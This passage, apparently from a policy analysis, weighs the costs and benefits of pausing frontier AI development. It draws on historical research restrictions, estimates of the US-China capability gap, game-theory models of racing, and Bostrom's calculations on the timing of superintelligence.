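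His article expressly left out drug safety, a serious omission in a cost-benefit study of a law that Congress passed because of thalidomide. He did take up safety in a longer work, which, according to *Reason*, considered the benefit of preventing a "typical" drug disaster through two more years of testing. Keeping thalidomide off the market doesn't count as a benefit of the 1962 law, because the FDA had already done that under the old one. The benefit would have to come from preventing later disasters.

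If the figure in Reason leaves out safety, as the article does, the law would break even if it prevented one disaster costing $3 billion to $4 billion every ten years. We can't use American records to estimate how often such disasters would happen without the law, since the law may be why the records contain none. A Cato Institute essay on drug regulation adds that people can't know a drug's risks or benefits precisely, and that weighing them depends on values that are hard to quantify.

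But Britain also offers some evidence of harms. Practolol, a heart drug sold there in the early 1970s, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it. It was never sold in the United States. A complete study of the drug lag would weigh injuries like these against the lives that earlier approval saved. Researchers could make this comparison because dangerous drugs mostly harm people in the countries that allow them.

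### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread. Scientists widely complied, though no law required them to. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules for the laboratories it funded in June 1976.

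Comparing against foreign laboratories can't show how much this moratorium slowed research, because the request applied to them too. The field's past is little help, since scientists had made the first recombinant molecules only in 1972. Nobody could have reliably forecast the field's progress from two years of work with a new technique, particularly one that was spreading quickly.

A researcher could instead compare the experiments that Berg's group wanted to postpone with the recombinant DNA experiments it considered acceptable. But the same scientists could do both, so some would probably have switched to the acceptable kind, which would make the loss look larger than it was. Furman and colleagues rejected other stem cell research as their main comparison for the same reason.

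Publication dates would not isolate the moratorium's effect either, because it lasted about seven months and papers take about that long to appear. A drop in papers in 1975 or 1976 could reflect the moratorium, the debate over what should follow it, or laboratories preparing for the NIH's rules. Those rules lasted much longer and may well have slowed research more.

The moratorium directly delayed an experiment by about seven months at most if someone was ready to do it in July 1974 and Asilomar then allowed it. Indirect delays could be longer if a scientist lost funding or moved to another subject, and some experiments remained off limits after Asilomar. The dates therefore give a reasonable idea of how long individual projects waited, but not of how many projects were delayed or what anyone lost by waiting.

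The moratorium's benefit is equally uncertain. The original danger was probably small, since laboratories went on to do enormous numbers of recombinant DNA experiments and no epidemic followed, even as the NIH gradually relaxed its rules. This doesn't prove that the moratorium was useless, because it gave scientists time to agree on precautions. When they resumed the riskier work, they did it in contained laboratories and often with weakened bacteria. Learning what would have happened without these precautions would have required doing the same experiments without them.

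### The gain-of-function pause

More scientists fell outside the American pause on gain-of-function research. In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such proposals was ready. Laboratories abroad and privately funded American ones could continue throughout.

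In principle, a researcher could study this case with the method that Furman and colleagues used for stem cells. The researcher would choose the most important earlier papers on these viruses, count the American and foreign papers that built on them, and use another branch of virology as the comparison field. But the pause initially affected only about 20 projects, and the NIH later allowed roughly half of them to continue. With so few projects affected, a researcher could easily see that certain experiments had stopped but would find it much harder to detect any effect on the wider study of these viruses.

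The years just before the 2014 pause are also a poor baseline, because some influenza research was already restricted for part of that time. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers agreed to a worldwide pause on experiments that made bird flu more contagious. They planned it for 60 days, but it lasted a year.

During the pause, the government commissioned a large study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, including the chance that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic, but not the harms and benefits of the pause itself. To estimate those, an evaluator would also need to know which experiments the pause stopped and whether laboratories elsewhere did them instead.

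### Applying the results to AI

The stem cell estimate doesn't directly apply to an AI moratorium. The Bush policy withdrew federal funding from some of the research, but scientists with other funding could continue. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private capital, so a similar limit on public funding would barely affect them. A legal ban on training would apply regardless of who paid, so developers couldn't continue with other funding as Harvard did. The initial loss would therefore probably be larger than in stem cell research, and the recovery slower.

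The effect of a restriction also depends on its length. American stem cell scientists needed about three years to find donors, build separate laboratories and arrange foreign partnerships. AI developers could move staff and chips to permitted projects within days, but a six-month pause would end long before they could make changes on that scale. The stem cell losses of 2002 and 2003 are therefore a better guide to a short pause than the smaller losses of later years, although stem cell research and AI development move at different speeds.

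Both well-studied restrictions favoured large organisations. The richest universities recovered best from the stem cell policy. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation tightened. Neither case involved a complete halt, during which a big company's better lawyers and larger financial reserves might matter less. But both cases support some smaller AI companies' worry that a slowdown with expensive conditions, such as audits or secure facilities, would favour their larger competitors.

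Measuring the loss would be harder in AI than in biology. University scientists publish their results and cite one another, so Furman and colleagues could follow a line of research across countries. Frontier developers keep many of their methods secret. If a moratorium made them more secretive, citations would fall even though the research continued. Furman and colleagues warn that their method fails when a policy changes what people cite.

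Even a perfect count of papers or drugs would leave out most of what people want to know about a moratorium. A 40 per cent fall in papers could remove much less than 40 per cent of the research's value if scientists dropped their least promising projects first. The loss could also be larger, because the 2001 policy kept federal money away from the newer cell lines, which scientists thought had more potential. Papers also did not quickly become treatments. The first clinical trial of a therapy made from human embryonic stem cells began in 2010, so the number of papers missing in 2003 is a poor measure of how many patients suffered from the delay.

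The four restrictions were meant to bring different benefits. Supporters of the stem cell policy wanted to avoid encouraging the destruction of embryos, and counting publications could not show whether that was worth the lost research. The drug law was meant to protect patients from useless or harmful medicines, and researchers could at least look for those harms in Britain. The effects of the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses are the hardest to measure. Those pauses also had the aims closest to those of an AI moratorium, because both were meant to prevent a rare disaster that might spread across borders.

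## What changes if a rival carries on?

Economists could estimate the effects of the restrictions on stem cells and drugs because some researchers remained free to continue. AI development has had a restriction of this kind since October 2022, when the United States began limiting China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American developers are a possible comparison group for the restricted Chinese developers. An American pause would be risky if China did not join it, because Chinese companies could use the time to catch up.

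### How far behind Chinese developers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. More recently, according to a reply in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a level that an American model had first passed exactly six months earlier.

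The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. For open-weight models from all countries since January 2026, Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months, or 8 points on its index. But the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points would take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

One reason for the difference is that the best score rises in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching a follower's model with the nearest leading model above or below it understates or overstates the gap, and recommends fitting a smooth line to each group instead.

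A rival's lag in months also depends on how fast the best score is rising. A developer that stays 8 points behind is 16 months behind when the best score rises by 6 points a year, but only about 7 months behind when it rises by 14. The narrowing that the UK institute found could therefore partly reflect faster progress everywhere, and isn't by itself evidence that the chip controls have stopped working.

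According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch. Converting a percentage lead into months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and 8 points on Epoch's index is only about 5 per cent of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Rankings are no easier to interpret, as one comparison site ranked the earlier Kimi K3 third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

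All these estimates may understate the American lead, because they date models by their public release. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds about two months to the gap.

### What the gap shows about the chip controls

A difference-in-differences estimate of how far the controls set China back requires the gap before October 2022, when they began. Epoch's average gap of seven months only covers 2023 onward, so it can't be taken as the effect of the controls. If Chinese developers were already 12 months behind when the controls began, they have gained ground since, but if they were two months behind, they have lost five months.

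Even a reliable earlier figure wouldn't settle the matter, because American companies have also had much more money. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to both the export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. The controls may explain part of that difference, since a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them. But China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

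The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, based its estimate of the gap on compute instead. According to ChinaTalk, it estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It then estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures.

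A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so if they all count equally, each is worth about 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). Nobody knows how much compute Chinese laboratories would have had without the controls, but suppose it were a quarter of the American compute instead of a sixteenth. The controls would then account for two of the four doublings, and would have set China back 6.5 months before any copying.

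The 16-fold ratio is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and the AI Futures Project earlier estimated it at five to one. Both figures compare whole countries, not leading laboratories. At 3.25 months per doubling, they imply leads of about 10 and 7.5 months. If the measured gap is seven months, copying would have saved Chinese developers only about three months or half a month, respectively, instead of six.

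Some AI developers certainly copy their rivals. The think tank CNAS (2026) writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several Chinese organisations extracting capabilities from their models on a large scale without permission. In September the FBI and two other American agencies made the same accusation. ChinaTalk describes one campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with Claude. Ideas also spread without this kind of copying. Epoch AI points out that researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct other laboratories' methods from public information, and that a breakthrough shows competitors what is possible. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other companies soon followed.

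Copying makes the controls' measured effect on Chinese developers smaller than it would be if those developers had to work alone. Smuggled chips, chips rented through foreign data centres and chips bought before the controls also reduce the measured effect, just as VPNs did with Italy's ban. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If so, the gap could widen in 2027 even if the chip controls had no further effect.

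Even a perfect estimate of the controls' effects would be better evidence about a cap on compute than about a moratorium. The controls reduce followers' compute but leave them free to train whatever they can and to learn from a leader. A moratorium would stop frontier training altogether, and if it stopped the leaders, followers would have nobody ahead to copy.

### How a one-sided pause uses up a lead

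The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up with an American leader that had halted. These estimates fit together if Chinese developers would slow down once they had no new American work to follow:

time to catch up = present gap ÷ follower's speed

Here, the rival's speed is a fraction of the leader's pace when it made the same progress. Closing a four-month gap in 12 months requires a third of that pace, and closing an eight-month gap in the same time requires two-thirds. If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, they would catch up in four to eight months.

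| Length of a full American halt | Four-month gap, China keeps its pace | Eight-month gap, China keeps its pace | China needs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | China needs 2 more months | China needs 6 more | China needs 10 more |
| 6 months | China passed the US after 4 | China needs 2 more | China needs 6 more |
| 12 months | China passed the US after 4 | China passed the US after 8 | China has just caught up |

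A six-month halt could therefore lose the lead or use up only half of the catch-up time, depending largely on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also takes 12 months as the longest a leader can delay before a rival might overtake it. That isn't independent support for the AI Futures Project's estimate, because Gan's numbers follow the group's worked example.

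Slowing down instead of stopping makes the lead last longer, but doesn't increase the total delay possible before it runs out. If American developers worked at half speed while China kept its pace, their lead would shrink by half a month each month. An eight-month lead would last 16 months, and by then American progress would be eight months behind schedule, the same as after an eight-month halt.

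These figures all allow less time than people who want a slowdown hope for. Amodei thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. But Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the United States took one extra year on its own, it would use up even a 12-month lead.

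ChinaTalk argues that the type of slowdown matters. Each step in capability requires multiplying compute, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose fairly little ground. On the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American compute would remove one doubling, or about three months of the 13-month advantage. If companies instead kept building models but delayed their release by six months, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But a release delay would not slow the development of dangerous capabilities inside American companies, so it would do little about the danger that most worries supporters of a pause.

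Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its advantage in compute will increasingly translate into more AI researchers and faster work. He considers the objection that China could pool its compute while American companies compete. With a nine-to-one advantage, an American company would need more than a ninth of the country's compute to have more than all of China. The largest American companies may well have that much, but pooling would still remove most of the advantage. He also considers the possibility that export controls fail, which would make a slowdown more dangerous by reducing the advantage it depends on.

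Some policymakers may never consider the US lead large enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that a lead of six to nine months meant "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way would probably also object to giving up a month of a two-year lead.

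The harm from losing the lead depends on how much the winner gains. In *Who'll Win AI Race?*, an interview published by Homeland Security Newswire, the Harvard economist Jason Furman says the race has no finish line. He compares the best models to ever-faster cars, whose top speed matters to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else. He makes exceptions for cybersecurity and some advanced research. The cybersecurity exception is important because a state that fell a few months behind in that field might be unable to defend itself against its rival.

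### When self-interest favours stopping

Many opponents of a pause argue that each country gains by continuing AI development no matter what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper from May 2026, uses game theory to work out when that is true. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

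In the model, two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. A pausing state can still win because it continues development more slowly and with full precautions, so the model's "pause" is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a halt.

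Let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let B measure how much speed a state gains by racing. The state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1

and does better to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The paper's starting case has W = 1 and B = 1.5. With those values, the formulas give the following minimum costs of catastrophe, in multiples of the value of winning safely.

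| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.0 |
| Follower with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two equal states will race if both think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If both think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other doesn't. Between those values, each wants to do whatever the other does, so both may pause or both may race. Both would prefer a joint pause in this range, but pausing alone lowers a state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 18 per cent, so the outcome depends on trust.

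The pattern changes with a strong leader. If the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses to avoid it, while the follower races because racing gives it a better chance of overtaking. Critics of a one-sided pause fear this outcome. Above 3.7 both states pause, and below 1.0 both race.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the winner's advantage is 0.5 instead of 1, the minimum costs for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.3 and 3.9. Greater uncertainty about who can build superintelligence, or whether anyone can, also makes a pause easier, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling the paper's measure of this uncertainty lowers the minimum costs to about 0.8 and 2.2.

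These results depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If a government puts the risk at 1 per cent but still expects the same gain in speed from racing, the cost at which it would join a mutual pause rises, for equal states, from 1.6 to about 38. The paper doesn't cover that case because its states gain speed only by accepting more risk. A government that thinks it can race quickly and fairly safely has much less reason to stop than the model implies.

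The paper argues that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts, governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But it doesn't estimate C as either government sees it, so nobody can tell which of the outcomes currently applies. It also leaves out repeated decisions, domestic politics and the possibility that the loser later builds its own superintelligence.

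### Racing at an expected loss

Competitors may keep racing even when the possible catastrophe is large. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms, not states, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Racing can be rational because a firm that holds back still faces the danger its competitors create.

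The papers disagree less than they seem to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that equal states can also end up racing when both would prefer to pause, and that additional competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain. The papers differ mainly in what might help. Two states that already prefer a joint pause mainly need to trust each other. For firms, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider policies that change incentives, including mergers, resource limits and binding commitments, and find that these help only in some conditions.

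In their model, giving every firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but it can raise or lower the chance that AGI proves disastrous once it arrives, depending on the size of the market. Export controls or a compute cap could therefore delay AGI and still leave firms devoting too few resources to safety.

### Amodei, Lifland and China

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a passage from his September essay quoted by Qian, he says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep export controls and make the lead as large as possible, while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China. His argument assumes that Chinese developers wouldn't slow down when American ones did, an assumption ChinaTalk disputes.

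Lifland would instead use some of the lead to try to get an agreement with China, pausing first and then negotiating. If the talks failed, American companies would resume development slowly while the United States tried to slow China down.

This plan makes most sense if both governments already prefer a joint pause but doubt each other. An American halt would then give China a reason to believe that the United States would keep its side of a deal. If the Chinese government thinks the danger is small, a halt would only give its companies time. Chinese officials have warned publicly about AI's threats to security and governance, according to The Korea Times, but their warnings are weak evidence of what they would give up to avoid those threats.

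Suppose a six-month pause has a 20 per cent chance of producing an agreement, and an agreement would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is then 2 points. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the United States resumes with a smaller lead. The pause is worthwhile if the smaller lead raises the chance of catastrophe, or of something equally bad, by less than 2.5 points, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. These numbers are invented, but they show that Lifland's argument can hold even if negotiations are unlikely to succeed. Amodei could accept the calculation and still reject the pause if he thought a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

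In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher compare an internationally coordinated halt with an American government project to win the race. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under the halt and high under the project. These ratings are judgements by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and apply only if the halt holds. They don't show that pausing alone is a good way to bring about an international halt.

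An American pause would produce some evidence about China's response, but the evidence would be hard to interpret. If Chinese progress slowed, the government might have chosen restraint, or Chinese companies might have had less American work to copy. American negotiators would need some way to inspect Chinese data centres to tell the difference.

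## How large is the cost of waiting?

A pause could mean losing ground to China. It could also delay new medicines and economic growth. Researchers estimate the harm from that delay by combining present death rates and incomes with assumptions about what more capable AI would do.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about AI, asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence.

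### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he estimates that the average person would live 40 more years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

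Let x be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching gives a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. The general version of the rule is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before and q1 after. In the simple case, m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400, and q0 equals q1.

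The high threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is not an argument against a temporary pause. Someone who accepts the figure could still want to wait five years if waiting made the launch much safer.

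### What one year's wait costs

To study waiting, Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk over time while people go on dying at 2.5 per cent a year (1/40). Suppose a year's wait cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 18. Launching now gives 0.80 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years. After a year, about 97.5 per cent of people are still alive to benefit, and they have also lived through the year itself:

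0.975 × 0.82 × 1,400 + 1 ≈ 1,121

The two options are practically equal. The same proportional cut in risk gives a different answer when the risk starts lower or higher.

| Risk now | Risk after a year | Expected years, launching now | Expected years, waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 1,330 | 1,305 |
| 20% | 18% | 1,120 | 1,121 |
| 50% | 45% | 700 | 752 |

Waiting a year reduces the value of a launch by roughly 2.5 per cent, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by at least that proportion. Cutting the risk from 5 to 4.5 per cent raises that chance by only about 0.5 per cent, while cutting it from 50 to 45 per cent raises the chance by 10 per cent.

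### The best delay

Bostrom's formula for the best delay, t*, in years, is

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

where p0 is the risk of launching today, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the speed at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. When the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

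| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress can make waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. If the risk of dying in the launch falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once that risk reaches about 19 per cent. At that point, people alive today would lose more to ordinary deaths during another year's wait than they would gain in safety.

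Some people value benefits less the further off they are. Discounting future years at 3 per cent a year lowers that break-even risk from 19 per cent to 15 per cent, and lengthens the best delay at a starting risk of 50 per cent from 9.4 years to 11.3. Discounting removes most of the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces how much the danger of dying soon counts.

A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as now and the discount rate is unchanged, the break-even risk rises to 25 per cent and the 11.3 years fall to 6.7. However good life became, the break-even risk could not exceed 34 per cent in this example, because above that level the benefit of another year of safety work would still outweigh the loss from death and discounting.

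Bostrom also allows for people who value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, which would help explain why few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. When he sets the strength of this preference to the middle value he takes from studies of health choices, the threshold for launching now rather than never drops only from 97 per cent to 93 per cent, though the best delays get longer.

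He then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant pace. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore often favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A month's delay leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it happens, so if he is right, an earlier pause reduces risk less for the same loss of life. That conclusion depends on guesses about how fast safety research lowers risk at each stage.

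### What the death toll can support

Life expectancy, the median age and the death rate of 20-year-olds are data. The discount rate and the weight given to later years are value judgements, although surveys can inform them. The chance of catastrophe, the speed of safety progress and the effect of superintelligence on medicine are assumptions about systems nobody has built. The precise delays the formula produces are therefore no more reliable than these assumptions.

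Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. The model uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year. This rate is over three times too high at the start because it spreads deaths evenly across everyone's remaining 40 years, when most people alive now will die decades from now, in old age. The difference largely averages out over a delay of several decades, but for a delay of a year or two the model greatly overstates the harm of waiting.

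With the actual death rate, a year's wait that cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 18 gains about 20 expected years per person instead of breaking even. A wait that cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 4.5 still loses expected years, but only about two per person instead of 25. The break-even risk falls from 19 per cent to about 6.

This correction can change whether a short pause is worthwhile. Lukas Gloor, in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, argues that pausing could be right even if the risk of AI ruin were only 5 per cent, although some people would die preventable deaths during a five-year wait. At Bostrom's death rate, a five-year pause could not be worthwhile at that level of risk, even if it removed the danger. At the actual rate, it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 5 per cent to below about 1.7 per cent, which is a large but possible reduction.

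Multiplying 170,000 by the length of a pause gives a number of deaths, but not the number the pause would cause. For six months the product is 31 million. To turn that into a cost, we would need to know how long the pause really delayed new cures, what share of deaths those cures would prevent, and how likely they were to arrive at all. Suppose a six-month pause delayed them by three months, they would prevent half of all deaths, and the chance of getting them was 50 per cent. The expected loss would be

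170,000 × 91 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.9 million deaths

That is an eighth of the simple product, but still a terrible number of deaths. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would prevent about 82 million expected deaths, so a pause with this death toll would have to lower that chance by about 0.05 percentage points to break even. This comparison treats every death as an equal loss, which makes sense if medicine could restore the old to full health. If it couldn't, most of the people who died during the pause would have had fewer years left than the average person killed in a catastrophe, so their deaths would be a smaller loss by comparison.

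### Humanity's survival as the measure

The answer changes a great deal when the aim is to protect humanity as a whole. Bostrom describes a model from 2021 by Binder, which weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the background danger that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. In Binder's rule, it's worth waiting as long as each year's delay raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk. If safety work lowers the launch risk at a steady rate r and the background risk is h a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

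h ÷ (h + r)

If background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety progress cuts AI risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting lowers total risk until AI risk falls to about 1 per cent. A system with a 20 per cent risk today would take around 30 years to reach that level. In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait with the same rate of safety progress is eight months.

The mathematics of the two models is nearly identical. If h is 2.5 per cent, Binder's rule gives 20 per cent, close to Bostrom's answer. Binder and Bostrom disagree about what counts as a loss during the wait. Ordinary deaths make up nearly all of the loss in Bostrom's model but count for nothing in Binder's, because they don't end humanity.

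Under the same rule, individuals who care only about their own survival should accept different levels of launch risk, and an average cost of waiting hides this conflict. A healthy 20-year-old, with a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, should wait until the launch risk is below about 0.7 per cent. Someone so old or ill that their yearly chance of dying is 10 per cent should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. Bostrom similarly concludes that the old, sick and poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He adds that a government which gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour a shorter delay.

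### Growth and the value of extra money

In a 2024 economic model by Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

A small example shows why. Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, incomes stay flat without it, and running it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income, and that every doubling of income brings the same benefit. If c is income as a multiple of today's, the planner should stop when a further year of growth is worth no more than the expected loss of life:

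0.10 = 0.01 × (6 + ln c)

The planner stops after 40 years, when incomes are about 55 times as high as today. By then the AI has had a 33 per cent chance of killing everyone. Now suppose the technology is the same, but each doubling of income brings half the benefit of the one before. The planner then stops after only four and a half years, when incomes are 57 per cent higher than today and the total risk has reached about 4 per cent.

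The cost of a delay depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If AI raised growth from 2 per cent a year to 10, starting a year later would leave incomes about 7 per cent lower in every later year, unless developers caught up after the pause. Under one assumption, that loss matters just as much to a rich society as to a poor one, while under another it matters only a tenth as much once people are ten times richer.

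Longer lives change the result because an extra year of healthy life doesn't lose its value as quickly as an extra car. Bostrom reports that when Jones allowed AI to reduce mortality, the tolerable risk rose greatly. The case that waiting would forgo very large benefits therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. Jones also argued in 2016 that safety is like a luxury good, which people want more of as they get richer. If he is right, a wealthier world might choose to slow down even if AI posed no greater danger to it.

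Slowing economic growth could raise the total risk of catastrophe, according to a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, a society goes through a period when it is advanced enough to build doomsday technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth gets it through that period sooner. This argument against slowing down is weaker for an AI moratorium if most of the danger comes from AI itself, because halting AI would then halt most of the danger too.

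### Future generations, consent and worse outcomes

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence would probably make lives far longer. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. He finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the wider analysis for later work, but Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause". He writes that the prospect of Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares.

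Bostrom's earlier writing shows how much the restriction matters. In his 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett notes that Bostrom once concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it cut the risk to humanity's future by one percentage point. Barnett thinks that argument is weak too. It relies on the assumptions that twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good, that people alive today are replaceable, that a long delay wouldn't make the eventual civilisation worse, and that future benefits shouldn't be discounted. Someone can reject those assumptions and still care whether humanity has descendants. Giving even modest weight to future people moves the answer from Bostrom's months towards Binder's decades.

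Häggström also objects that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A defender of his approach could reply that a moratorium also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, so the status quo needs consent too. That is a fair reply to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it is weaker against a delay of a year or two, which leaves most people able to choose later.

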